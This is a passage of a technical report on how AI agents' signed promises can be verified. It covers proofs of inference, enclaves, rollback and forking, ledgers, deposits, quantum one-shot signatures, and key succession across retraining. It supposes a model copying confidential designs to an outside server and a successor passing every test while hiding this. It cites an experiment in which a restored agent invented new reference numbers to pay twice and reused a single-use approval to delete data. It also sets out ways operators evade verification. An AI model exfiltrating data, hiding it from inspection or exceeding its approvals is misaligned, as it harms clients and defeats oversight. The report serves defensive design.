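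The full sampled proof has also run only on a very small model, where it took 450 seconds. Tests on larger models used a handful of samples or covered one part of the check. FlashProve's slower check of exact tokens is better for the firm's purpose.

### Signing only what has a proof

A proof of inference contains no signing key, so a developer who wants a signed promise has to add a signature. A signing service can hold the key and follow a fixed rule of signing y, together with c and a hash of x, only if the proof is valid for c, x and y. The firm then receives a signature of a few kilobytes and can leave the gigabyte of proofs with the service. The prompt should include the firm's name, the date and a fresh challenge, because otherwise the developer could reuse an old promise made to someone else.

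Requiring the signing service to check a proof before it signs a message only helps if someone enforces the rule against the developer. A developer that runs the service can sign without a proof. If the service is a program in an enclave, attestation can show that it checks proofs before signing. The enclave does not need to contain the model, the weights or a GPU. With threshold signing, the enclave and a trustee could each check the proof before using their share of the key.

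The firm should still keep a copy of the proofs, because someone who later steals the signing key can sign false promises but cannot produce proofs for them. FlashProve's proofs rely on hash functions rather than the elliptic curves whose security is now in doubt.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions a public commitment by Anthropic to develop provable inference for "signing" its models' outputs. One reason given for developers to want this was protection against insiders and tampering. For that purpose, the company can run the checks itself.

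### Weights that do almost no work

Gong and colleagues show that a proof can be valid for a nominally large model even if most of its layers have no effect. A layer of a language model computes a contribution and adds it to its input. If the committed weights multiply that contribution by zero, the layer passes its input on unchanged. A provider could advertise an 80-layer model in which 70 layers do this, and run only the other ten to answer customers. When someone demands a proof, the provider runs all 80 layers and produces a valid one, because every equation holds.

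Their other construction makes the layers wider but keeps the useful numbers in a small part of the extra width. Neither construction requires training, and both give exactly the same answers as the smaller model. The proof system works correctly in both cases, because the weights with commitment c do produce y from x. Customers are wrong to assume that a valid proof for a big model means the provider did a big model's work.

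The trick is worthwhile only if customers rarely ask for proofs, since proving takes far more computation than the trick saves. Gong and colleagues assume that providers answer first and prove only audited requests. They also exclude open models, whose weights anyone can inspect.

Empty layers matter less to an engineering firm that chose the model for its discretion than to a customer who pays by model size, provided that the firm's tests came with proofs for the same c. But a proof, like an attestation, does not reveal behavior that the tests missed, so a commitment means little until someone has examined the committed weights. An auditor with access to the weights could examine them and publish the findings with c. Proofs for c would then show the firm that the messages it receives came from the audited model.

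Regulators might also use such proofs to check that a company serves only approved models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods for governing AI systems in use, including ways to monitor and verify them. Fifteen were "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already had the basic technology in production, even if it was not yet good enough for regulation. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the resources to cheat. The ratings date from September 2026, before FlashProve, but even with faster proofs, whoever runs the model would still choose the weights.

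### When the model runs on another company's servers

Many agents use a model that belongs to another company, so their operators do not have the weights and cannot produce a proof of inference. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) propose an identity document for each agent that lists its configuration and the kind of evidence required for each component. For the outside model, the evidence can be a notarized transcript of the web connection.

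Both ends of an ordinary secure connection hold the same keys, so an agent's operator could forge the model company's half of the conversation. In the usual notarized design, a third party, the notary, holds part of the operator's keys during the session, so the operator cannot forge replies alone. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript, normally without seeing its contents. The operator can later reveal the prompt and the reply while hiding its password for the service.

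This takes much less work than proving the computation because the amount depends on the length of the conversation, not the size of the model. Grigor and colleagues found that it typically took less than three times as long as a direct request. They also built a trading agent that attaches evidence to each decision. For public data such as prices, the agent uses a method that needs less computation, in which a program in an enclave passes on the request.

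Suppose the engineering firm deals with a small company whose agent runs on a large developer's model. A notarized transcript would show that the promise came from the developer's servers and that nobody at the small company wrote it. The firm would have to trust the notary not to collude with the small company, and the developer to run the model it names, as TEE_HEE's team trusted OpenRouter. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified and do not collude with the operator. They also acknowledge that the operator can withhold replies it doesn't like.

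### Inputs, reruns and other keys

A proof of inference shows which prompt the model received, but not whether the statements in it were true. If the developer reveals the whole prompt, the firm can at least check whether the prompt described the promise as part of a rehearsal. FlashProve-Next keeps system prompts secret, so the firm would know only that the provider used the prompt it committed to. That prompt might tell the model to agree to every request for confidentiality, and the promise would then reflect the instruction more than the model's own tendencies. Suzuki's tiny agent has the same limitation, since its operator chooses the inputs.

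As with attestation, the developer can try many prompts privately and prove only the run it likes. A FlashProve proof takes about as much compute as 72 runs, so proving one run after 5,000 trials adds less than 1.5% to the total. With exact proofs, repeating the same prompt doesn't help, because each prompt has only one valid reply. FlashProve accepts only the most likely token by default, and Solberg's system takes its random choices from a number that the customer supplies. If the firm writes the entire prompt and picks the number, the developer has nothing left to vary, but the firm could then try different prompts itself until the model gave the reply it wanted.

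A proof also doesn't show who else can use the signing key. Three engineers with copies of the key could not forge a promise that carries a proof, but they could sign a document without one, such as a notice releasing the developer from its obligations. The firm can reject any signature that comes without a proof, but it would have to persuade everyone else who relies on the key to do the same. Even then, someone who copied the weights and the random data used in the commitment could run the prover on a single GPU, prompt the model however they liked, and obtain genuine proofs of its answers.

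## When several copies share one key

Suppose the operator of a design-reviewing agent sells exclusive service by the month. One instance signs a promise to work only for a bridge builder in March 2027. That afternoon a second instance, with the same weights and signing key, signs a promise of the same exclusivity to the builder's main competitor. Both signatures are valid, and each could come with a valid proof of inference, because the committed weights generated both promises. Neither client can see the other's contract. If a client asks its instance whether March is still free, the instance finds no other booking in its memory and says yes.

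Several copies may share a key without the operator having planned it, since companies routinely run many instances to serve many customers. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, warns that hundreds of instances can present the same credential at once, for example to inflate their numbers in a vote.

### Duplication, forks and rollback

Contradictory promises can arise in several ways:

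- In plain duplication, the operator starts several instances from the same weights and gives each the key. They have no clients or conversations in common.
- In a fork, the operator copies an agent together with its memory, and the copies continue separately. Both have a record of the agent's earlier clients, but neither has a record of what the other signs next.
- In a rollback, only one copy runs at a time. It signs for the bridge builder, and the operator then restarts it from a state saved that morning.

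From outside, rolling an instance back to an earlier state looks like forking it. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, notes that an attacker who can roll back one instance gets the same two "split brains" as an attacker who runs two instances in parallel.

Many agent frameworks already let people restore an agent to an earlier checkpoint after an error. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent send money through a simulated bank, then restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The bank rejected repeated requests with the same reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number each time. It paid twice in all ten trials, and never did so without the restore. In another test, the agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, then used the same approval after a restore to delete another customer's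 data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, but never when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

A rollback may also restore only part of an agent's state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that removes malicious code from a project and records that the project has passed a security check. Rolling back the files restores the malicious code but leaves the record of the passed check in place. Similarly, a restored agent could still have the bridge builder's payment in its accounts but no record of the promise.

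### Why an enclave does not prevent copies

An enclave hides the signing key from the operator, but the operator still decides how many enclaves to start and which saved file each one receives. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) models an enclave as a program that computes each new state from the old state and an input. An honest operator starts the enclave from s₀ and feeds it i₁ and then i₂, which gives s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) and s₂ = f(s₁, i₂). In a rollback, the operator stops the enclave after s₁, gives it the old file for s₀, and feeds it i₂. In a fork, the operator starts two enclaves from s₀ and gives i₁ to one and i₂ to the other. In both cases, an enclave processes i₂ with no record of i₁.

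Sealed storage does not help, because every enclave running the same program on the same chip can open the same file. If the file contains the signing key, they can all sign. Each also passes attestation, and Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot tell them apart. The hardware does prevent an operator from copying a running enclave's encrypted memory.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications built on SGX and found 14 that an operator could exploit by running several copies. Three of the 14 already used a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up, to protect against rollback.

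### Hardware counters

The enclave raises the counter, for example from 7 to 8, before it signs a promise. It then seals its updated list of promises with the number 8. After a restart, the enclave compares the number in the sealed file with the hardware counter. If the operator supplies the older file, the enclave finds 7 in the file and 8 in the counter, and refuses to continue.

Two enclaves that start at the same time both pass this check. Briongos and her colleagues show how an operator could exploit this in BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, even after a proposed counter-based fix. The operator pauses one enclave after it raises the counter and waits until the other has raised it too. Both then read the same value and seal different data under it. An enclave could catch this if, before every signature, it checked that the counter had risen by exactly one since its own last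 step.

Copies on the same machine can also detect each other. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) presents CloneBuster, in which each enclave keeps filling an agreed part of the processor's cache with its own data. If another copy is running, the two keep pushing out each other's data, and both notice the delay. CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4%, but it cannot detect a copy on a different machine.

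Hardware counters are slow to increment. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds for an SGX counter and cites another measurement of 95. That is fast enough for promises, but *CRISP* (2024) reports that the counters in standard security chips wear out quickly. Wilde and colleagues report that most platforms no longer support SGX counters.

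A counter also stays with its machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes moving an enclave to a new machine by adding the old counter's final value to the new counter, which starts at zero. If the old machine has been destroyed, nobody can read that value.

### A group that remembers the latest state

Several machines can together serve as the counter. Briongos and Soriente describe ROTE and Narrator, in which enclaves on different machines record the latest state of other enclaves. Suppose there are four machines and the agent needs acknowledgements from three before it releases a signature. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, so two contradictory eighth steps could both succeed only if at least two machines acknowledged both. The group can therefore tolerate one faulty machine. The agent can keep signing if one machine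 is offline, but not if two are.

The delay is about one network round trip, perhaps a tenth of a second between continents. The system is most vulnerable at setup, because an operator who sets up the group twice has two groups, each with its own memory. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this, and Narrator relies on a blockchain.

The clients themselves could form the group by regularly comparing what the agent has told them. But they would have to trust each other and stay online, and the bridge builder is unlikely to share its contracts with its competitor.

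### A ledger that accepts one next step

A public ledger can enforce a single history for everyone. It stores the latest step number and state hash for the agent's verification key, and the agent signs a promise as follows:

1. The enclave sends the ledger the old state's hash, the new state's hash and the promise's hash.
2. The ledger accepts the entry only if the old hash matches its record, and then updates the record.
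3. The enclave waits until the entry is final and releases the signed promise.
4. The client checks that the ledger contains the promise's hash.

A forked copy that starts from the same old state fails at the second step because the recorded hash has changed. Suzuki's program on Solana rejects competing steps by the same rule. The copy can continue only from the new state, which includes the promise to the bridge builder.

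The agent could still promise March to the competitor knowing that March was taken, and the ledger would accept the promise as the next step. To prevent that, the ledger can keep one slot for exclusive service in March 2027 that the agent can fill only once. Before paying, the competitor checks that the slot contains the hash of its own contract.

This limits the agent to the ledger's speed. Wilde and colleagues report that, on average, a new block arrives every 12 seconds on Ethereum and every 10 minutes on Bitcoin. Both ledgers can split briefly into competing versions, so a careful client waits longer. The operator also controls the enclave's connection and can show it an outdated ledger, so the client should check the ledger for itself, through at least one honest computer. Wilde and colleagues found that operators of Phala, a blockchain whose programs run in enclaves, could run two copies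 of a program and choose which one answered a client, so the client could receive an out-of-date answer.

### Teleport

Account-Link's *Teleport*, an unaudited prototype, lets someone else post exactly once from a person's X account. The account's owner can also add a rule for a language model to enforce, such as allowing only posts about cute cats. X's own permissions would allow unlimited posts, so an enclave holds the access credentials and enforces the limit. Because the operator could roll the enclave back to the moment before the post, Teleport uses a ledger as a counter.

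Teleport's *AUDITING.md* describes the solution. For each single-use link, the enclave creates a token on the Base blockchain, and it sends the post only after someone has redeemed the token there. Restoring an old copy of the enclave does not restore a redeemed token.

*TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a magic show livestreamed on YouTube in which they used a version of the system. Volunteers gave the show access to their X accounts so that all of them could post the same message together. A program on another blockchain, Arbitrum, acted as the counter. The enclave read the blockchain through a commercial data service, so false data from that service could have undermined the limit. Sun and colleagues would prefer the enclave to follow a blockchain directly, and to use one that is unlikely to reverse its entries.

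If two copies of an agent see that the same token has been redeemed, each might sign a different promise. The redemption should therefore include the promise's hash, so that both copies can sign only that promise.

### When the agent is offline

An agent with a hardware counter can sign offline because the counter is in the same machine. An agent that depends on a group or a ledger has to wait for the connection to return. It could give the client a provisional promise that takes effect only if it appears on the ledger by the next day, but then the client would have to wait.

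If the agent's machine fails, the ledger still accepts only a step from the latest state. If that state is lost, nobody can continue the agent's history, and careful clients would reject anything new the key signs. Operators should keep encrypted backups elsewhere. The enclave key that decrypts them must also survive, for instance on an independent key server.

| Remedy | Typical delay per promise | What stops the agent from signing |
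|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | 60 to 95 milliseconds | The machine fails or the counter wears out |
| Group of four machines | One network round trip | Two of the machines are offline |
| Public ledger | 12 seconds to 10 minutes, or longer for certainty | The ledger is out of reach, or the latest state is lost |

### A separate key for each copy

An operator who needs many instances can give each its own key. Wilde and colleagues describe enclaves that generate a new key pair whenever they start and never save it, so even two copies on the same chip have different verification keys. Someone still has to record which keys belong to the agent, for example by signing a certificate for each copy with a parent key, which might be divided between an enclave and a trustee. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, uses the verification key as the name of a short-lived helper agent,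 so nobody has to look up the key in a directory.

Suppose the certificate for copy 17 allows it to accept design reviews worth up to $50,000 each until 31 March 2027, and does not allow it to certify others. A client who receives a promise from copy 17 checks that

1. the parent's verification key is the one the client already trusts;
2. the parent's signature on the certificate is valid;
3. the certificate has not expired and nobody has revoked it;
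4. the promise is for a design review worth no more than $50,000;
5. the promise includes the client's own challenge, and its signature matches copy 17's verification key.

If copies may certify further copies, the client has to compare the last certificate with every one above it. For example, *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, requires each certificate to be at least as narrow as the one directly above but lets a certificate leave some limits open. Suppose the parent restricts copy 17 to one client's files, copy 17's certificate for copy 18 names no files, and copy 18's certificate for copy 19 names another client's files. A check that compares only neighbouring certificates can accept this chain even though the parent never allowed access to the second client's files.

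A limit on each copy does not limit the total. A hundred copies with $50,000 certificates can commit the operator to $5 million even if each accepts only one contract. The parent therefore has to track the total it has authorized, and it must not be forked or rolled back itself. Because it signs only when a copy starts, it can record every certificate on a ledger despite the delay. It can also issue only one certificate for exclusive service in March, so the competitor would see that the copy it was dealing with had no authority to offer it.

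To revoke copy 17, the parent publishes a signed notice naming that copy's key, and the other copies can keep signing. In *InterSAGE* (2026), another protocol for agents, revoking a parent also revokes everything below it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more selective system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

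Revocation should end a copy's power to make new promises without cancelling its old ones, or the operator could escape a promise by revoking the copy that made it. The client needs dated evidence, such as a ledger entry, that the promise came before the revocation notice. A client who is offline will not see the notice, so certificates should expire quickly. In *Agent Authenticator*, cloud agents' keys last for a single task.

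That design also numbers each key's signatures. If the number fails to rise, the service that receives the signatures revokes the key, because this suggests a clone. But each service has its own key and receives only that key's signatures, so two clones that deal with different services would not trigger a revocation.

### Deposits that contradictory signatures forfeit

A deposit gives the operator a reason not to promise exclusive service to two clients for the same month. The operator locks money in a program on a blockchain. Anyone can submit two signed promises, and if both signatures are valid and the promises name different clients for the same month, the program pays the deposit to those clients. The program does not need to determine which copy signed, or why.

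The deposit must be large enough that the operator can't expect to profit from selling the same month twice. If a second sale brings in $20,000 and the two clients have a 10% chance of discovering each other, the deposit must exceed $200,000. If every exclusive promise must appear on a public list, discovery is almost certain and a deposit slightly above $20,000 is enough. Selling the month to ten clients brings in $180,000 extra, so the deposit must also increase with the number of copies that can sign. It must stay locked until the promise has ended and clients have had time to complain.

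Schnorr's scheme can penalise a double signature without any program to compare the promises. The parent's certificate fixes in advance the value of g^r that the agent must use for March. A second promise for that month would reuse the same r, so anyone with both signatures could calculate the signing key and take any money the key controls. The operator should use this key for nothing else, and a time lock must stop the operator from withdrawing the money first. ML-DSA is less suitable because its signer often has to discard an attempt and retry with a new random value.

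An honest agent can also lose its deposit by accident. If it is restored from a backup, it could sign for March again, much as Zheng and colleagues' agent paid twice. A program can recognise contradictions only if they are in a standard form. It can compare two bookings for the same month, but a human arbitrator would have to decide whether a promise of confidentiality conflicts with an offer of "market research" to a competitor.

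### Signing keys that nobody can copy

Quantum physics offers a way to stop copying altogether, because no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, and anyone who can read it can copy it. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures it, which leaves only one of the two values.

Ben-David and Sattath proposed quantum tokens for digital signatures in 2016. According to *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (2025), each token lets its holder sign one message of their choice on the issuer's behalf, but the issuer can make as many tokens as it likes. An operator that issued its own tokens could therefore make a second one and still sell March twice.

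In 2020 Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry defined one-shot signatures. Anyone can generate a classical verification key together with a quantum signing key, but nobody, not even the person who generated the keys, can feasibly produce valid signatures on two different messages under that verification key.

In a toy version, the signing key is a combination of the strings 001, 010, 100 and 111. Each string is a signature on the message given by its first bit. To sign 1, the signer measures the first bit. If the result is 0, the signer applies a special operation that moves the remaining combination to the strings starting with 1. The signer then measures the other bits and gets, say, 100. The verifier runs an obfuscated program that tests whether 100 belongs to the set without revealing the other members. The measurements destroy the combination, so the signer cannot then sign 0.

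With three-bit strings, anyone could guess another member of the set. The largest example in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* uses 210-bit strings, and its set contains about a billion of the 2^210 possible strings.

The agent's parent key could certify one such verification key for a promise of exclusive service in March. The first instance to sign with the matching signing key would destroy it, so no ledger would be needed. An agent could also sign the next verification key along with each promise, forming a chain that could not branch. A client who received the whole chain would see every earlier promise, or at least its hash.

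Amos and colleagues' security proof had a serious flaw, and one component lacked an explicit construction. Shmueli and Zhandry repaired both in work that includes *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025). Their scheme signs one bit at a time. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) handles longer messages, and *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) makes the signing keys much smaller, though its proof treats the hidden programs as perfect black boxes. The latest construction, in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026), could let clients keep their existing software because its signatures verify under an ordinary signature scheme, provided that the scheme resists a strong kind of quantum attack.

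According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, most of these schemes depend on indistinguishability obfuscation with an especially high level of security. Obfuscation methods meant to withstand quantum computers rely mainly on the hardness of learning with errors, a lattice problem related to the one behind ML-DSA. Whoever creates the obfuscated programs could forge signatures if they kept a copy of the secret inside them.

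None of this is close to practical use. The 2026 circuit design needs between 206 and 2,438 error-corrected qubits to sign a single bit. That estimate uses smaller parameters than the security proof requires and leaves out obfuscation, which the designers consider too resource-intensive for now. They also found that their simplified circuit still lets an attacker make two signing keys for one verification key, and they suggest only a possible fix. The agent would also need a quantum memory to keep each key intact until it signed. Hunger, Kilian and colleagues (2026) report in *Practical quantum tokens* that simpler kinds of quantum token have been demonstrated experimentally for the first time.

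A one-shot key also doesn't record refusals, so a developer could rerun the model until it agreed to the promise and only then use the key.

### A copy without a key

All these methods control who can sign, but a copy can do harm without signing anything. Suppose an instance with its own certified key signs a promise to keep the engineering firm's designs confidential, and the firm uploads them. The developer then loads the saved conversation into a second instance, which has no key and has made no promise, and asks it to summarize the designs for the firm's competitor.

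If a copy runs without signing anything, the counter does not advance and the ledger receives no second entry. The signer's certificate remains valid, and its deposit is safe because nobody has a contradictory signature to submit. A one-shot signing key would not help either, since anyone with access to the weights and the conversation can copy them like any other files.

Some promises are harder to evade by using a copy without the key. Such a copy cannot spend money that the key controls, and a client who pays for exclusive service will probably insist on a signed contract, which the copy cannot provide. But the copy can break a promise of confidentiality just by producing text.

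The firm can make such copies harder to create by sending the designs only to an attested program that erases them after the session. If the program never saves them to disk, the firm has to upload them again after a power failure. The program would also have to discard the conversation, because a later instance could learn almost as much from the agent's saved notes about the designs as from the designs themselves.

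## Carrying a key across retraining, fine-tuning and retirement

Suppose in May 2027 the developer discovers that the model sometimes repeats confidential text when a user asks for a translation. The developer fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples, and the leak stops. The engineering firm's designs are now safer, but the model has a new weight commitment, as it would if the fine-tuning had changed only one weight.

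Whether the signing key survives a change to the weights depends on what the enclave's measurement covers. If it covers the weights, as in Tinfoil's design, an enclave running the modified model cannot open the sealed file that contains the key. If the program hashes the weights only after starting, it can load any weights and still open the file.

### Sealing to the content or to the publisher

*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) defines the two identities that Intel's SGX gives every enclave. MRENCLAVE is the measurement, which covers the code and data, their position in memory and their security settings. MRSIGNER is a hash of the publisher's verification key. The publisher signs each program before distributing it, and the hardware checks the signature before recording MRSIGNER. All of a publisher's programs share this value,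 however much they differ. A program can seal a file to either identity.

Suppose the measurement covers the weights and the program seals the signing key to MRENCLAVE. After the repair, the model needs a new key, and the firm sees it as a new party that has made no promise. Nobody can use the old key with other weights, but the developer can get out of the promise by changing one weight and giving the designs to the resulting model. Anati and colleagues recommend sealing to MRENCLAVE when old secrets should stop working after someone finds a vulnerability, which fairly describes a leaky model's signing key.

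If the program seals the key to MRSIGNER, the repaired model opens the file and keeps signing under the old key. A model that the developer had trained to sell designs could do the same. According to Intel (2016), the simplest sealing function in its developer kit uses MRSIGNER by default, so developers who don't choose a policy get this one.

SGX also lets publishers give each program a security version number. A program can open files sealed by its own version or earlier ones, but not later ones, so the leaky model could not read what the repaired model seals. The numbers restrict old programs but not the publisher, who assigns them. The leaky model can also still open the original file, and both versions could then sign at once. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an update procedure for small devices that avoids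 this by passing the old enclave's data to a newer version from the same publisher without ever running both versions at the same time.

### Letting the old model name its successor

A compromise is to seal each key to exact weights and have the old key sign a statement naming its replacement. In the example, the statement would say that the key for the repaired weights W₁ replaces the key for the original weights W₀ on 1 June 2027 and takes on every promise on an attached list. The new key also signs the statement to accept those promises. The firm checks both signatures and can then hold the repaired model to the old promise.

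The developer can abuse this by rerunning W₀ until it approves a bad successor. W₀ also has little basis for refusing, because its only information about the new weights is the developer's description.

The developer can also retrain the model until it approves its own succession. Suppose W₀, when asked to approve a successor that sells designs, would agree only once in a million requests, but would approve a small change 90% of the time. The developer could split the retraining into 20 small changes, each making the model slightly more compliant, and have each version approve the next. If every version agrees 90% of the time, this takes only about 22 requests. The firm can guard against this by requiring tests of every successor against W₀ rather than against its immediate predecessor. If the key is sealed to MRSIGNER, the developer can skip the small steps, retrain the model until it is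 willing to approve the succession, and let that version sign with the old key.

### Adding an outside trustee

A trustee can countersign each succession after testing the new weights. Neither the developer nor the trustee can then install a bad successor alone, but the trustee can block a good repair, out of caution or to extract a higher fee.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns rules built into AI chips, describes a more general version in which an update needs approval from any k of n parties. An update can change how the hardware accepts later updates, so a single careless approval could remove the trustee from every future decision. The paper also considers a fallback version that users can always return to, and warns that nobody can patch its flaws without the users' cooperation. A permanent right to return to W₀ would let the firm bring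 back the translation leak at any time.

The firm itself could be the second approver. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests, as future work, that both parties approve each new version before it receives any keys, and that the old version's authorization then ends. This would work for one client, but if 200 clients shared the model, any one of them could keep the leaky version in service for the rest by refusing to approve its replacement.

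### Public logs and waiting periods

Apple keeps a public log of approved software for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log, and nobody can remove a release undetected. The developer could publish W₁ in such a log, and a key server could give the signing key only to listed versions.

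The developer could still list a harmful model openly, and outsiders may not be able to examine an entry immediately. Apple, for example, allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new release.

For ordinary programs, clients can check more than the log entry. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), each client rebuilds the program from source code it has examined, and accepts the measurement only if it matches the rebuilt program's and appears in the log. Few enclave projects allow this. In *They don't care about this* (2026), Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues examined 115 projects and could reproduce the measurements of only ten, three of them using non-public information. Of the 12 developers they interviewed, one described reproducibility as a priority. For weights, the equivalent of rebuilding from source would be to repeat the training.

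A waiting period gives clients time to react. If a new version takes effect 60 days after its log entry appears, the firm can test W₁ and leave if it objects. But leaving does not remove the designs from the developer's servers. The enclave should therefore store them encrypted with a key that the firm releases separately to each version it accepts.

Waiting also leaves the translation leak open for 60 days after the log has drawn attention to it. An exception for urgent repairs would fix that, but the developer could call any change urgent unless a trustee had to agree.

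### Proofs of fine-tuning

A developer can prove how it made W₁ from the original weights, W₀. Most work on these proofs covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition beside them. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves a single training step on an example without revealing the example or the weights. The proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of how each added weight should change, and the change itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate that links the starting weights to the final ones.

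In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how the finished model performs instead of proving how it was trained. The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range, and the developer publishes its weight commitment. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot train on them. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights.

| | Liao and colleagues | Akgül and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
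|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | One step on one example | A whole fine-tuning run | A finished model's score |
| Model size | 3 to 13 billion parameters | Not reported | 1.1 to 13 billion |
| Proving time | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 41 to 131 seconds for a 512-token test, main operations only |
| Checking time | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
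| Data to send | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 4 to 6 MB | Not reported |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, one GPU would need almost three days to prove 1,000 single-example steps, or more than nine if it had to redo every commitment each time. That is practical for an occasional repair, and several GPUs could prove different steps at once. But the commitments in zkLoRA rely on an elliptic curve, so the firm should be wary of using them as evidence in 2028.

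The proof of training shows that the developer followed a declared procedure, but that procedure could still be harmful. Akgül and colleagues' certificate also fixes a list of data sources, which would let an auditor check the training data. A proof of the model's score is closer to what the firm wants to know. An auditor could write new requests for confidential text and have the developer prove that W₁ is more likely than W₀ to refuse them. Like any test, this one could miss a secret phrase that triggers leaks.

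If the firm trusts the hardware, the developer can fine-tune in an enclave with a system such as PAL\*M, whose attestation added very little time. Xia and colleagues also mention having several companies repeat the computation, with a referee to settle any disagreement. This works if at least one company is honest.

### Statistical tests of ancestry

Even without a training record, an examiner can look for signs that one set of weights came from another. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, while the weights of models trained separately from different random starting points have little in common.

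Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply together the matrices in each block of a model, remove a pattern that all trained models of this type share, and compare what remains. On small test models, this separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants perfectly from unrelated models. It also correctly classified ten public relatives and lookalikes of Llama 2.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) tests whether one model was derived from another by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its test and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. A positive result means only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. Bin Adil and Aamir built the tool partly because of a dispute in 2025, when an anonymous group reported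 a correlation of 0.927 between parts of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

These tests need both sets of weights, so the firm would have to rely on an auditor. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It compares the next words that two models predict for random prompts, and uses unrelated models to estimate how often answers agree by chance. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. Heavy fine-tuning can defeat the test.

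Thakur and Khoury's test shows that two models share ancestry, but not which one came from the other. If the developer built W₀ from a popular open model, every other company's version of that model could pass as a relative. Researchers designed most of these tests to catch someone hiding a model's origin, but here the developer wants to demonstrate it. The developer could start from W₀, train the model to leak secrets, and still pass. Conversely, a new model trained from scratch to imitate W₀'s answers would fail tests based on weights, even if it kept secrets as well as W₀ does.

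### Retirement

A promise that lasts until the end of 2028 may outlive the model that made it. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* guarantees the company's newest models only until 9 November 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, but does not commit to acting on them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to others on request. Anthropic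 did not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

A retired model's stored weights can't sign anything on their own. Restoring the signer would take the weights, the program, suitable hardware and a surviving copy of the key, which may be lost if the developer scraps the only chip that can open the sealed file holding it. Keeping a copy of the key is risky, because the developer could run the old model in private and have it sign a notice releasing the developer from a promise. It would be safer to use the old key to sign a final list of open promises and who takes them over, and to have the enclave erase the key once the list is in a public log.

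If the enclave has erased the designs, retirement does little harm to the confidentiality promise, since a deleted file stays secret without anything running. But keeping a promise to warn the firm in 2028 about a supplier's leak requires a running system with access to the supplier's messages and a reason to honor its predecessor's commitment.

### Whether successors weaken commitments

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others an accurate picture of its intentions and future behavior. By this definition, the prospect of a successor weakens a system's promises. The firm's tests show how W₀ behaves, and even W₀'s sincere predictions of its own conduct hold only until the next retraining. A system that could rewrite itself would be even harder to rely on, because it could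 make a promise and then remove whatever inclined it to keep that promise.

Leskelä is more hopeful on this point. Early advanced systems may be too opaque for others to verify their intentions, but a system could rebuild itself to be easier to inspect, and its successors could make stronger commitments. Leskelä acknowledges that an inspection may miss what the system did before the rebuild. W₀ could copy the designs to an outside server, and W₁ could pass every test and truthfully say that it had no plans to reveal them.

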